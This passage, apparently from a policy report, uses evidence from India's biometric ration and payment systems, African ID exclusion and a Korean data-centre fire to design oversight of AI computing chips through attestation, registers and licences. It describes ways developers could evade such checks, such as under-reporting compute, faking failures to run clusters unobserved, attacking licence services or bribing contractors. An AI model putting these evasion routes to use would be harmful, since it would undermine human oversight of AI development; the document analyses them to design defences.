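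Muralidharan and colleagues worked with the state government to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts received the devices. The rollout began in August 2016 in 87 of them and in April and May 2017 in the other 45. The sub-districts were in ten districts, chosen at random from 17, so the results represent the 15.1 million ration beneficiaries in those 17 districts. Interviewers visited a panel of about 3,800 households up to four times and asked what they had received. The economists then compared the answers with the government's shipping records. They needed both sources because shipping records don't show who went without and households don't know what the dealer received.

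#### Fingerprint checks alone

The first comparison covers January to March 2017, when 91% of households in the early areas said their shop was authenticating purchases, compared with 6% in the areas scheduled for later.

In the waiting areas, leakage was 20% of the value shipped. The fingerprint checks did not reduce it, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.7 percentage points to a rise of 6.6. This isn't surprising, because the government was still sending every shop its full supply. There were also few impostors to catch, since at most 3% of cards belonged to people who didn't exist. In a typical month 15% of households received nothing, and nearly all were real families who wanted their grain.

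The average household received about as much as before, but collecting it became harder. Unsuccessful trips to the shop doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 per household per month. The total cost of collecting rations, counting time and fares, rose 17%, from 41 to 48 rupees a month.

The share of households receiving nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points, which implies that nearly 300,000 people lost their rations. This estimate is only marginally significant, but the results are much clearer for the 23% of households that had no Aadhaar number linked to their card before the rollout. Their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 points, or about half, and the value of what they received fell by 49 rupees a month on average. Households with linked cards saw no significant change. Since 23% of 10 points is 2.3 points, the unlinked households account for almost all of the increase. They were also poorer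 and less educated than the others.

This was because, when the dealer typed in a ration card number, the device listed only the household members with a linked Aadhaar number. If nobody had one, there was no name to select, so the family could not attempt a scan. A linked customer whose scan failed three times could ask for a one-time code by phone, but a family without a linked member could not, and no manual override was available in practice. Published authentication failure rates would not have counted these families, because they never attempted a scan. The effects were no worse where mobile signals were weak, although many people had expected poor coverage to be the main problem.

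Some families also lost their cards. Between October 2016 and May 2018 the state deleted 144,161 ration cards in the study districts, 6% of the total. It deleted 36% of the unlinked cards and 2% of the linked ones. Muralidharan and colleagues found that 88% of the deleted cards belonged to real households, although the government described the cards as fake. The researchers Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi report on the website Ideas for India that nobody told the cardholders. They write that Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl whose family had lost its card, died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

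#### Cutting supplies to match the records

In July 2017 the state began reconciliation everywhere at once. It calculated each delivery of rice and wheat roughly as follows:

delivery = this month's entitlements + last month's unclaimed entitlements − recorded stock.

Consider a shop whose customers are entitled to 1,000 kilograms a month. The dealer hands out 900 and sells the other 100 on the open market. The device records only the 900, so after eleven months it shows 1,100 kilograms in stock. The formula then gives 1,000 + 100 − 1,100 = 0. The government sends nothing and expects the dealer to use his stock, which he has already sold. With only two months of records, the same shop would show 200 kilograms in stock and receive 900.

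Jharkhand had both kinds of shop. In the early areas, where devices had been recording for eleven months, the average shop had 7,715 kilograms of recorded stock when reconciliation began. In the later areas, with two months of records, the average was 3,346 kilograms. The table compares each group's July figures with the levels predicted from the previous six months' trend. The column for fingerprint checks alone compares early areas with waiting areas.

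| Change per ration card per month | Fingerprint checks alone | July 2017, eleven months of records | July 2017, two months of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value shipped to shops | +12 rupees | −182 rupees | −92 rupees |
| Value received by households | No significant change | −62 rupees | −20 rupees |
| Leakage | No significant change | −120 rupees | −72 rupees |
| Share of households receiving nothing | +2.4 points | +13 points | +4.3 points |

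Leakage fell sharply in July, but dealers passed on about a third of the cut to households in the early areas and about a fifth in the later ones. An estimated 1.2 to 1.7 million more people received nothing that month, depending on when districts outside the experiment got their devices. Officials granted dealers more and more exceptions over the following months. Over four months, deliveries to the early areas averaged 86 rupees per card below trend, and households bore 49% of the cut. Dealers and customers complained, and the government suspended the policy after four months, then tried again in August 2018.

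Muralidharan and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if every shop had begun with a recorded stock of zero. Areas were chosen at random to get devices early, so the researchers could measure how the damage grew with the recorded stock and extend the pattern to zero. By their estimate, this "clean slate" would have cut leakage by 13.4% of the value shipped, more than three-quarters of all leakage, without reducing what households received. The extrapolation is fairly short, since 15% of shops had recorded stocks below a tenth of a month's supply. But it assumes that the extra nine months with a device affected the outcome only through the recorded stock. That could be wrong if, for example, dealers got better at manipulating the records with practice.

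#### Why people signed for grain they didn't receive

When the economists compared the devices' records with the interviews, they found that households had regularly signed for more grain than they received. Reconciliation gave customers a reason to do this, because any grain that nobody signed for stayed in the shop's recorded stock, and the government would eventually subtract it from a delivery. A woman entitled to 20 kilograms whose dealer offered her 15 could refuse to sign for 20, but the shop might then have less to share out in a later month. Signing for the full 20 benefited both her and the dealer at the government's expense. Drèze and his co-authors also describe dealers who took fingerprints without handing over any grain, and others who told customers that a successful scan had failed.

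A fingerprint shows who was at the reader, but not how much grain changed hands. Signed records of AI computing could likewise misstate the amount used. If an agreement limited how much computing a cloud customer could use, the customer and the cloud company would both gain by signing for less than the customer used. An inspector would need a measurement that neither controls, such as the power readings that Baker and colleagues propose comparing with reported computing.

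### The dispute over leakage

Drèze, Khera and Somanchi had studied the same reform in 2017 by surveying 890 households in 32 villages, and concluded that it had brought "pain without gain". They welcomed the experiment's results on fingerprint checks, which agreed with theirs. But they thought that Muralidharan and colleagues had misled the public by writing in newspapers and on Twitter that requiring Aadhaar had reduced leakage. The randomised part of the study shows no such reduction. Leakage fell with reconciliation, which began everywhere at once and soon collapsed.

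Drèze and his co-authors also saw the fall in July as a temporary recovery of past leakage. Suppose a dealer has 500 kilograms left over from earlier months. The government sends him nothing, and he hands out the 500. Leakage for that month, measured as grain shipped minus grain received, is minus 500 kilograms, even though he has only given back grain he had kept. As they read the estimates, leakage in the fourth month was already above its earlier trend. They considered the clean-slate estimate very speculative and argued that simpler smartcards could probably have supplied the same records.

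In their reply, also on Ideas for India, Muralidharan and colleagues accepted that they should have told readers which results came from the randomised experiment, but they defended the finding on reconciliation. Shipments of rice and wheat fell abruptly in July, while those of sugar, salt and kerosene, which the policy didn't cover, did not. The fall was larger in areas where random assignment had produced longer records. Even before July, dealers in the early areas expected the bribe for a shop licence to drop by 72%, presumably because they foresaw less opportunity to steal, though only a minority of dealers answered that question. Muralidharan and colleagues also noted that their critics accepted the estimate of how much exclusion reconciliation caused, which relies on the same method.

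Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020), in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, answered that they wanted evidence of a lasting reduction, which a policy that collapsed within months couldn't provide. The lack of a randomised comparison, they said, had never been their main concern.

Muralidharan and colleagues make the stronger case about what caused the fall in July, because nobody has offered another explanation that fits the timing, the goods affected and the difference between areas. Their critics are right that the study can't show whether the gains would have lasted. Both sides agree that fingerprint checks alone did not measurably reduce leakage. An AI agreement would probably achieve as little if it collected attestations but nobody acted on them.

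### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The same three economists had earlier found much better results from biometric checks in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. For *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2014) randomised the order in which 158 sub-districts, home to 19 million people, introduced biometric smartcards. The cards were for wages from a scheme that guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year, and for pensions. Local bank staff checked people's fingerprints and paid them in cash in their own villages.

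Workers got their wages ten days sooner and spent 21 fewer minutes collecting each payment. Household income from the work scheme rose by 24%, though the government spent no more on it. Leakage fell by about a third in the work scheme (10.8 percentage points) and by nearly half in pensions (2.9 points). More people also found work through the scheme, probably because it was harder for officials to claim wages in the names of people who hadn't worked.

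The economists found no sign that the system made poor or vulnerable people worse off. They ranked households with and without the new system separately, from worst to best, on outcomes such as payment delays and amounts received. At every point in the ranking, households with the system did at least as well as those without it. This rules out widespread exclusion of the kind seen in Jharkhand, where more households received nothing. Some households could still have lost out, because one household's loss could be hidden by another's gain at the same point in the ranking.

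Andhra Pradesh had introduced the cards over several years and let staff pay people manually when a fingerprint check wasn't possible. After two years, only about half of payments used the new system. Muralidharan and colleagues later attributed this slow pace to the state's wish to give poor people time to enrol. But in 2014 they had reported that senior officials wanted to convert every payment and ran into logistical and political obstacles. The gradual introduction that protected people may therefore have been partly accidental.

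In Andhra Pradesh, leakage in the work scheme fell by a third even though about half of all payments bypassed the check. Overrides are often criticised because a corrupt official can commit fraud by claiming that a check has failed, and here the reduction in leakage was concentrated among people who had received a card. People without a card gained little protection against theft, but they kept their payments.

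The two experiments can't show how much of the difference came from overrides, because neither state assigned overrides at random. Andhra Pradesh also had more fake claims to catch, paid cash instead of grain and brought the payment point closer to people's homes. Muralidharan and colleagues think the underlying difference was political, with Andhra Pradesh wanting to improve the service and Jharkhand wanting to save money, and that these aims shaped their choices about overrides.

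### Exclusion at enrolment in Uganda and Kenya

Jharkhand's unlinked families still had a ration card on which someone could correct the link. People whose underlying identity record is missing or wrong have a harder problem, because they fail the identity check at every service that relies on that record.

Uganda has required patients to show a national identity card at public health centres since 2019, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. Older people also need one to receive a cash grant. Privacy International's *ISER & Others v Attorney General of Uganda & Another* cites a 2021 report estimating that up to a third of adults had not yet received a card. An opinion piece by a law student in The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, lists worn fingerprints, travel costs and forgotten personal details among the obstacles to enrolment.

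Cards can also contain errors. At least 43,000 older Ugandans have complained that errors in their recorded date of birth keep them from the grant, according to allAfrica's *43,000 Elderly Ugandans Locked Out of Sage Benefits Over National ID Errors* (2026). Some can't afford to get the error corrected. The number wrongly excluded could be higher or lower, since some people never complain and some complaints may be unfounded. The programme pays about 318,000 people out of a potential 2.4 million, but that gap doesn't show how many people identity cards exclude.

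Even people with a correct record may not have the card. *NIRA stuck with 5.4 million uncollected national IDs* (The Observer, 2026) reports that the registration authority was holding 5.4 million newly printed cards in September. The authority's director blamed a staff shortage after temporary workers hired for mass enrolment left. *Nira Staffing Crisis Leaves Millions of IDs Gathering Dust* (The Independent, Kampala, 2026) reports that 201 staff deal with the public, or one for every 27,000 waiting cards.

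Three civil society groups sued the government in 2022. The official who runs the grant programme replied in a sworn statement that there was no evidence of exclusion and that identification prevents duplicate claims, the Daily Monitor reported. According to the law student's article, the High Court acknowledged in 2025 that misfeasance by the responsible agencies had excluded eligible people, but it ordered no reforms.

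Kenya's problem came from two contradictory registers. During droughts, some Kenyan parents living near refugee camps registered their children as refugees to get food and medical care. When the children turned 18 and applied for identity cards, officials refused them because they were in the refugee database. Astariko (2025) reports in *State given 60 days to deregister Kenyans from refugee database* that more than 40,000 people were affected. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that they could not open a bank account or get a driving licence.

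The search correctly found these people in the refugee database, but officials wrongly treated an entry there as proof that someone was not a citizen. Correcting that mistake has taken years. Committees examined cases from 2015 and 2019, and the petitioners in a later court case listed 19,714 people in two counties whom the committees had cleared but who still had no cards. One petitioner, Sahal Abdi Amin, was eight when his uncle registered him in 2003. Officials refused him a card although he had a letter confirming that he was Kenyan.

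In *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025), the High Court of Kenya gave the government 60 days to remove from the refugee database everyone who had already been cleared. The government appealed, and in November the Court of Appeal suspended the order until it could hear the case. Its ruling, *Attorney General & 3 others v Initiative & 3 others* (2025), cites the risk of disrupting the national register and suggests that money could compensate the people who had to wait. The judges thus gave more weight to the possible harm of changing the register quickly than to the continuing harm of leaving it wrong.

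A chip register could produce similar cases. A company might buy second-hand processors in good faith and later learn that a previous owner had reported them stolen or that they match a list of smuggled goods. An inspector's letter clearing the company would help little if every automated check still used the old entry. The register's operator would need a deadline for updating the entry once an inspector had cleared the owner, and the chips should be able to keep running in the meantime.

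### Who would bear false refusals in AI oversight

Nobody has yet measured false refusals in AI oversight, because no large system refuses anyone based on a chip check. But Jharkhand's experience gives some idea of who would be affected. The families who lost most there were those whose records were incomplete when the checks began and who were least able to fix them.

Universities could easily be in that position. They often run equipment of different ages, bought with separate grants and moved between departments, so their register entries would tend to go out of date. A large company can assign staff to compliance, but a university laboratory may have one part-time administrator for its machines. For small developers, the risk is a false alarm that halts their work. If clearing one takes ten days, a company with fifty sites can move its work to the other 49, while a start-up that rents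 a single cluster has to stop until the alarm is cleared.

Cloud customers would suffer from failures they can't repair. Suppose a chip fails attestation because the cloud company installed the wrong software version. The customer loses the computing time but doesn't own the chip, can't inspect it and may not learn why the job stopped. Similarly, a customer at a ration shop can't clean the dealer's scanner. Chip users as well as owners should therefore have the right to contest a refusal.

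Owners of older chips most closely resemble the unlinked households. If regulators made the signed reports behind Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory without an alternative, every chip too old to produce them would fail, even if its owner was honest. Universities and buyers in poorer countries would probably own a disproportionate share of these chips. An alternative such as a declaration backed by occasional visits would cost more per chip, but regulators would not have to presume owners guilty because their chips lack a hardware feature.

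Buyers in countries under suspicion could face stricter rules, since the Chip Security Act would let requirements vary by region. Their location checks could also be less reliable, because near a border an ordinary network delay is enough to make a check inconclusive. An honest operator in Hanoi could therefore look suspicious. A regulator may have good reason to visit such places more often, because diversion is more likely there, but that doesn't make any individual failed signal stronger proof.

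Limiting the scope of the rules could prevent much of this harm. An agreement that covers only very large uses of computing, as Baker and colleagues propose, would exempt nearly all universities and small firms. Cloud customers would still share facilities covered by the rules, however. A check built into every exported chip would also affect far more owners than an agreement on large training runs.

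Overrides are also riskier in AI oversight than at a ration shop, because a developer could fake a failure to run a very large cluster unobserved for two weeks. For small users, the safest default is probably to let work continue while the operator investigates. For the largest clusters, an override should replace the failed check with another check, such as an inspector on site or a temporary limit on the links between groups of chips. The operator should record each override, because a site that needs one every month has either a technical fault or a developer who is hiding something.

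### Introducing the checks

#### A trial period without penalties

Jharkhand might have avoided much of the exclusion by running the devices for some months while dealers served everyone as before. Officials could then have used failed purchases to identify families without a link. But waiting alone would not have been enough. About 95% of households in the early areas already had a linked member when the economists measured the rise in families receiving nothing, and the rest needed either a visit from someone who could fix their record or a permanent override.

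A trial period also has limits as a test. Dealers faced no penalties during the first phase in Jharkhand. The devices recorded their transactions, but nobody cut their supplies, and leakage didn't fall. They had little reason to falsify the records until July, when the records began to determine how much grain they received. A trial of chip checks would likewise measure innocent failures fairly well but show little about how people will cheat once they can gain from it. It would also give would-be violators time to study the method.

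The case for a trial is still strong, provided it has a fixed end date. Without one, it could drag on, as the conversion to smartcards did in Andhra Pradesh. Before penalties begin, the operator should have to show that the false alarm rate at sites inspectors have already confirmed is below an agreed limit. Much of this testing could happen before any agreement exists. Nvidia, for example, could let independent researchers measure how often Fleet Intelligence wrongly flags a chip. If rivals later needed an agreement quickly, they wouldn't have to choose between penalties based on an untested system and months without enforcement.

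#### Publishing refusals

When grain shipments in Jharkhand fell, officials often cited the reduction as proof that they had stopped theft. The household survey showed that part of the reduction came from families who did not get their grain. A regulator who publishes only the number of suspicious chips blocked could make the same mistake. It should also publish how many of those blocks turned out to be wrong, how long they took to resolve and the size of the organisations affected.

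Even if the operator counted refusals honestly, the count would be incomplete. Jharkhand's devices had no record of a family that stopped coming to the shop, and they recorded some people as served who had received too little. To find such cases, someone independent of the operator would have to contact a random sample of chip owners and cloud users, including those with no recorded failure and those who had decided not to apply for access. Such a survey is affordable when it covers companies and universities instead of 15 million people.

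Publishing full details of each refusal could help smugglers learn what triggers the check. Readers might also recognise a data centre even without its name, because there are so few large ones. The public figures would therefore have to group cases broadly, while inspectors would see each case. Figures for very small groups may have to remain unpublished for a year or so.

#### Discrepancies from before enforcement

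Jharkhand did most of its damage by charging dealers for grain that had gone missing before reconciliation began. The clean-slate estimate suggests that forgiving those old discrepancies would have avoided this harm and kept much of the reduction in leakage, but it is an extrapolation and not conclusive. The direct comparison gives firmer evidence, since areas with eleven months of recorded stock suffered much more than those with two.

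For AI, the equivalent of old recorded stock would be chips that appear in sales records but not at any declared site, or gaps in logs from before an agreement. Penalties for these discrepancies would give owners a reason to hide them. The penalties could also hurt third parties. For example, a cloud company might respond to a fine or a cut in its chip supply by dropping its smallest customers.

Unlike grain that a dealer sold last year, however, a missing chip can still be used to train a model. In a case like Megaspeed's, an inspector could ignore how the gap between imports and the physical count arose but would still need to know where the processors are now. An amnesty should therefore cover past transactions only if the owner declares the chips or accounts for their loss by a set date. It should also exclude chips acquired after its announcement. Otherwise a government that expected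 an agreement could buy as many undeclared chips as possible before it took effect and then declare only some of them.

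## Outages, fraud and refunds in payment systems

In Jharkhand, a customer and a dealer could both gain by signing for grain that was never handed over. But the two sides of a payment usually have opposite interests, so either the shop or the customer will complain if the record shows the wrong amount. Payment operators can therefore catch many errors without inspectors, although their systems still break down and thieves still use them to steal.

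### How an instant payment works

Suppose a customer pays a shop 500 rupees through UPI.

1. She scans the shop's QR code, and her app sends a payment request to the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) through a partner bank.
2. She enters her PIN, which the app encrypts so that only her own bank can read it.
3. NPCI passes the request to her bank, which checks the PIN and her balance and debits 500 rupees.
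4. NPCI instructs the shop's bank to credit 500 rupees.
5. Both banks report back, and NPCI sends a confirmation to the customer and the shop.
6. Several times a day, NPCI works out what each bank owes the others overall, and the banks settle those net amounts through their accounts at India's central bank.
7. Each bank compares its own ledger with NPCI's list of payments and investigates any differences.

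A typical payment takes ten "hops" between these parties, according to Business Standard's *UPI outages* (2025). The parties all rely on NPCI's central switch. Srikanth Lakshmanan of the Cashless Consumer project, quoted in Angel One's *UPI Outages Explained*, calls NPCI "a single point of failure" because a customer's PIN can't reach her bank without it.

Pix follows much the same sequence but settles each payment separately. Brazil's central bank moves the money between the two institutions' accounts within seconds, so no bank builds up debts to another during the day. But this speed also means that anyone who can send valid orders in an institution's name can empty its settlement account almost immediately.

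### Why payment records partly check themselves

The customer, the shop and their two banks each have a record of the 500-rupee payment, and NPCI has a fifth. Most errors cost somebody money and make at least two of these records disagree.

| What goes wrong | Who loses | How it comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| The payer's bank debits her, but the payee gets nothing | Payer or payee | Either one complains |
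| The payee's bank credits the same payment twice | Payee's bank | Its ledger doesn't match NPCI's list |
| The payee gets the money, but the payer's bank never debits her | Payer's bank | It owes money in settlement that it never collected |
| The payer picks the wrong recipient | Payer | She complains, but all the records agree |
| A thief tricks the payer into paying | Payer | She complains, but all the records agree |

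India's central bank gives banks another reason to correct stuck payments. If a transfer between two people fails after the money has left the sender's account, the bank must return it by the next day or pay the customer 100 rupees for each day of delay. The deadline for payments to shops is five days.

Gizbot reported that on 1 April 2026, money left the accounts of customers at several large Indian banks without reaching the recipients. Early checks suggested that the fault was outside NPCI's core platform. Thousands of people at shop counters could see the problem without an audit, because they had received a debit message but their bills were still unpaid.

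Noticing an error doesn't guarantee a quick repair. NPCI's monthly tables, *UPI Remitter Banks*, show that State Bank of India had 14.35 million debits to reverse in December 2022 and succeeded with 95.9% of them, which left nearly 600,000. Airtel Payments Bank succeeded with only 56% of its 2.89 million. Customers whose reversals failed presumably had to wait for reconciliation or file a complaint to get their money back.

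### What the published failure rates measure

UPI carried 228.28 billion payments worth about 300 trillion rupees in 2025, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Payment System Report, December 2025* (2026). In November 2026, the monthly number of payments was 21% higher than a year earlier, IANS reports.

NPCI divides failed payments into business declines and technical declines. NPCI's *IMPS Bank Performance*, which covers an older payment system with the same categories, explains that a business decline has a cause such as a wrong PIN or an amount over the daily limit, while a technical decline comes from a system or network fault at a bank or at NPCI. The distinction is useful because a business decline often means the check worked, while a technical decline usually means a legitimate payment failed. Many of Aadhaar's published figures don't make this distinction.

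Rediff's *UPI Transactions Decline Rate Falls to 0.8%* reports that NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, said in November 2024 that technical declines had fallen from 8–10% of payments in 2016 to 0.7–0.8%. At today's 824 million payments a day, a 0.8% rate would still mean about 6.6 million failures each day.

The average also hides large differences between banks. Outlook Business' *UPI Transaction Failures* reports that technical declines in March 2025 were 0.02% at HDFC Bank and 0.9% at State Bank of India. State Bank handled 4.95 billion payments that month, so 0.9% means about 45 million failures. Rates change quickly too. Bank of Baroda's rose from 0.15% in November 2022 to 4.86% the next month, and had fallen to 0.03% by March 2025.

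Small banks often do worse. In February 2026, Baroda UP Bank, a regional rural bank, had the highest technical decline rate among the 50 largest participants, at 7.26%, according to Outlook Money's *UPI Cleanup Drive*. Airtel Payments Bank had the highest business decline rate, at 21.97%. The government has asked banks and NPCI to reduce failures and to establish whether faults or customers' mistakes cause most of them. The answer depends partly on how banks classify each failure, and banks have an incentive to attribute failures to customers because it makes their own performance look better.

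NPCI's monthly uptime figures look much better because they cover only its central switch. NPCI reports 100% uptime for December 2022, when State Bank of India alone had about 52 million technical declines. The operator of a chip check could likewise report that its server never went down while thousands of chips were failing to reach it. The operator should have to publish the failure rate at each data centre, or at least for each type of chip and network supplier, alongside its own uptime.

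### The UPI outages of spring 2025

UPI had several serious disruptions within three weeks. On 26 March unstable telecom networks stopped payments for over an hour, and on 2 April a fault in the network linking UPI's participants reduced the success rate to 50–60%, according to Business Standard's *UPI OUTAGES TRACED TO TECH GLITCHES BACKEND FAILURES*. The longest outage, on 12 April, lasted nearly five hours, according to Kapronasia's *UPI outages in early 2025 indicate need for tighter controls and monitoring*. At its worst, fewer than half of payments succeeded.

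The outage on 12 April began with "Check Transaction" requests, which banks can send to NPCI when they don't receive confirmation of a payment. BOOM's *UPI Faced a Crash This Weekend* explains that some banks sent these requests repeatedly without waiting for a reply, including for old payments, and created a backlog. Such a backlog can keep growing, because slower replies leave more payments unconfirmed and lead banks to send more requests.

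A limit on these requests might have prevented the outage. A participant in the system told Business Standard that nobody enforced any existing limits, because UPI worked with "trusted partners". NPCI asked the main bank responsible to stop sending the requests temporarily. It then told banks to wait 90 seconds before the first check and to make no more than three checks in two hours, according to Free Press Journal's *NPCI Asks Banks To Monitor API Requests Sent To UPI*. A circular on 21 May extended the controls to ten types of request, Business Standard (2025) reported.

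The banks did not need to be malicious to bring down a system that handles most of India's payments. An AI verification service should therefore enforce limits on every participant, including the most trusted.

NPCI's public explanations at the time were less informative. On 2 April it blamed fluctuating success rates at some banks, and on 12 April it mentioned only "intermittent technical issues", according to The Wire. It identified the repeated checks only after further analysis.

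NPCI published an uptime figure of 99.72% for that month, which appears to leave out three hours in which about one payment in five failed. Its record lists those 180 minutes and another 120 in which about half of payments succeeded. April has 43,200 minutes, so counting only the 120 minutes as downtime gives 99.72%, while counting all 300 gives 99.31%. An AI agreement's rules for counting failures should therefore cover partial ones too.

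Payments can also fail when the switch is working but customers can't reach it. Two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, carry more than 80% of UPI payments, and NPCI has not enforced its proposed 30% cap for any one app, according to Policy Circle's *Digital public infrastructure*. The article also reports that India has no public framework setting standards for uptime and backup systems across its payment, identity and health infrastructure.

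### Fraud that leaves matching records

Matching records offer little protection against fraud. National Herald's *UPI ends 2025 at record highs* lists phishing links, fake customer-service calls and stolen PINs as the usual methods on UPI. In each case the victim's bank receives a valid order and sends the right amount to the account named in it, so the records are correct even though the money has been stolen.

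India's finance ministry told parliament that reported UPI fraud cost 5.7 billion rupees in the year to March 2023, 10.9 billion the next year and 9.8 billion the year after. Payments also grew, so losses stayed at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 rupees for every 10,000 paid. These figures exclude fraud that victims never reported.

In Brazil, losses from Pix fraud reached about 4.9 billion reais in 2024, up 70% in a year. That was less than 2 reais for every 10,000 paid. This rate looks several times higher than India's, but differences in reporting may explain part of the gap.

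#### Getting money back through Pix

Brazil's central bank introduced a special refund mechanism for Pix in 2021. A fraud victim has 80 days to report the payment to her bank. Her bank notifies the recipient's bank, which freezes whatever remains in the account. The two banks then have seven days to decide whether the payment was fraudulent, and if it was, the recipient's bank must return the frozen money within 96 hours. The mechanism doesn't cover ordinary disputes about purchases, because a dishonest buyer could otherwise use it to take back a legitimate payment.

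In its first years the mechanism recovered less than a tenth of the money victims claimed. Thieves usually moved the money through several accounts within minutes, and banks could freeze only the first account. Since February 2026 banks have had to trace the money through later accounts too. Tracing should help, but it can't recover cash that a thief has already withdrawn.

An AI regulator could recover even less. If it discovers an illegal training run after the fact, it can fine the developer or take away the chips, but it can't undo the training. The developer can delete the model, but nobody can easily prove that no copy remains. AI oversight therefore depends much more than payment oversight on catching violations early.

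#### The theft through C&M Software

The largest known Pix theft, which came to light at the start of July 2025, did not require tricking any customers. Smaller Brazilian institutions often pay a technology company, such as C&M Software, to connect them to the central bank's systems. Police arrested a C&M employee who said he had sold his login details to the thieves. The thieves used C&M's systems to send payment orders in its clients' names, and the central bank's system accepted the orders as genuine.

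The money came from the clients' own settlement accounts at the central bank, not from customers' accounts. One client, BMP, lost 541 million reais (about $100 million), and press estimates of the total loss reached 800 million reais or more. BMP learned of the theft overnight, when another institution asked about an unusually large transfer. The records exposed the theft quickly, but by then the thieves were already converting the proceeds into cryptocurrency.

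The central bank disconnected C&M, which also interrupted Pix for institutions that relied on C&M but had lost nothing. At the end of August, attackers sent about 710 million reais in unauthorised transfers through a second connecting company, Sinqia. The central bank then capped individual transfers at 15,000 reais for institutions that connected through such companies, until the companies met stricter security rules.

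AI oversight could easily acquire similar intermediaries. Dozens of small cloud firms might hire the same contractor to manage their chips and submit the chips' signed reports, and one bribed employee of that contractor could send false reports for all of them. Brazil's cap suggests limiting how many chips one contractor's credentials can report on or authorise before someone else has to approve.

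### The fire at South Korea's government data centre

UPI's outages lasted hours, but South Korea's government took about three months to recover from a fire. It broke out on 26 September 2025 at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from the backup power supply. The fire destroyed the equipment behind 96 government systems. After the cooling failed, staff shut down hundreds more to protect them from the heat. People lost access to mobile identity cards, postal banking and the main website for official documents.

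The government first counted 647 stopped systems. About two weeks later it corrected the count to 709, after recovering the software it used to track them, which had been in the same building as the systems. Only about 30% were working again by then, and the last did not return until the end of December.

Most of the stopped systems had backups, but a storage service called G-Drive did not. It held 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, and the government said it had been too large to back up elsewhere. The fire destroyed all of it. About 750,000 officials could use the service, though only around 125,000 did. The Ministry of Personnel Management was particularly badly affected because it had required its staff to keep all their work there.

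If a fire destroyed NPCI's record of a payment, the two banks and their customers could reconstruct most of it, but many G-Drive files had no second copy. An AI register on one operator's servers would be as vulnerable as those files unless chip owners, inspectors and perhaps foreign governments held copies. Owners could keep signed copies of their own entries at almost no cost.

### AI chips that need a licence to run

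A customer can pay in cash during a UPI outage, but a chip that needed a current licence to keep working might have no alternative if the licensing service failed. In such a scheme, the service signs a short file that identifies one chip and sets how much work it may do, for example 30 days at full speed. The chip checks the signature and adds the allowance to an internal counter. The file has a serial number so that the owner can't load it twice. The counter falls as the chip works, and the chip stops or slows down when the counter reaches zero.

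The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since a technician can deliver the file by hand. Counting the chip's work is safer than relying on an expiry date, because the owner might be able to set its clock back.

A licence would let a regulator act against a violator without entering the building, which attestation alone can't do. But a failure in the licensing service could stop every chip that depends on it.

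#### A ten-hour outage

Suppose the service fails for ten hours and 100,000 chips need new licences for that whole time. Under the fail-closed setting, they all stop, and their owners lose a million chip-hours, worth $2 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. This excludes the harm to customers whose services went down.

On the fail-open setting, the chips do a million hours of unchecked work instead. If they resemble Nvidia's H100 and run at 40% of their peak speed, they could complete about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventh of the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

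One such outage would therefore help a cheating developer fairly little, and fail-open looks like the better setting for accidental outages. But outages may also be deliberate. A developer who can knock out the service repeatedly would benefit from fail-open, and under fail-closed a hostile state could halt a rival's AI industry by attacking a single target.

#### How long a licence should last

Longer licences reduce this problem, because most chips would still have some allowance left when an outage began. Suppose chips work continuously, their licences run out at evenly spread times, and owners can't renew early. On the fail-closed setting,

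chip-hours lost = N × (D ÷ L) × (D ÷ 2),

where N is the number of chips, D the length of the outage and L the length of a licence, both in hours, with D no longer than L. The fraction D ÷ L of the chips run out during the outage, and they stand idle for half of it on average.

But longer licences also give a violator more time. If the regulator refuses to renew, the chips can keep working for half the licence period on average.

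| Licence length | Chip-hours lost in a ten-hour outage | Chip-hours left after a refusal to renew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 208,000 | 1.2 million |
| 7 days | 30,000 | 8.4 million |
| 30 days | 7,000 | 36 million |

At the same assumed speed, 36 million chip-hours would allow about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the European threshold. A licence of about a week seems a reasonable compromise for large clusters. It reduces the loss from a ten-hour outage to 30,000 chip-hours, and a violator could keep working for only a few days before the licence expired. Smaller users, who could do less harm in a month, could have longer licences.

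No practical licence would last long enough to cover a three-month disruption like South Korea's, so the service would need a second site that could take over, with its own copy of the register and its own protected signing key. If each site were available 99.72% of the time, as UPI was in April 2025 by NPCI's count, and the two failed independently, at least one would be working 99.999% of the time. They would not be fully independent if they shared software or a network supplier. Inspectors should also be able to issue emergency licences on site.

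Restoring the service could cause a second outage. If 100,000 chips retried every second, they would send 100,000 requests a second, more than ten times UPI's average of 9,500 payments a second. To prevent this, each chip should wait a random and increasing time between attempts, and the service should ignore chips that don't.

#### Who can refuse a licence

Baker and colleagues advise that several parties should approve any enforcement action. This is harder to apply to licences, because a regulator can enforce by not renewing them. If two rival states both had to sign each renewal, either could shut down the other's chips by withholding its signature. Requiring both to sign a refusal instead would let a state protect its own violations. An independent panel might decide disputed cases, but it would have to do so before the licence expired and the chips stopped working.

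For many purposes it would be safer to let chips continue during an outage and check them later. Each chip would count its operations and send a signed total when the service returned, much as banks reconcile payments they have already made. This works only if owners cannot alter the counter, so it suits a domestic regulator dealing with ordinary companies better than it suits rival states. It also gives the regulator no way to stop a dangerous run before it finishes.

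### Which AI records have a second party

A late check would be more convincing if someone outside the developer had also kept a record. Some AI records have a second party with a reason to keep them accurate, but the most important ones generally don't.

| Record | Second party | That party's interest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time that a customer rents | Cloud company or customer | Strong for the bill, weak if both want to stay under a legal limit |
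| Electricity supplied to a data centre | Power company | Strong if it charges by the meter |
| Sale of chips | Buyer or seller | Strong for number and price, weak for the final destination |
| Result of a safety test | Outside tester | Weaker if the developer chooses and pays the tester |
| Harm caused by a deployed system | Injured user | Strong, but the user sees only the system's output |
| Training run on the developer's own chips | None | None |

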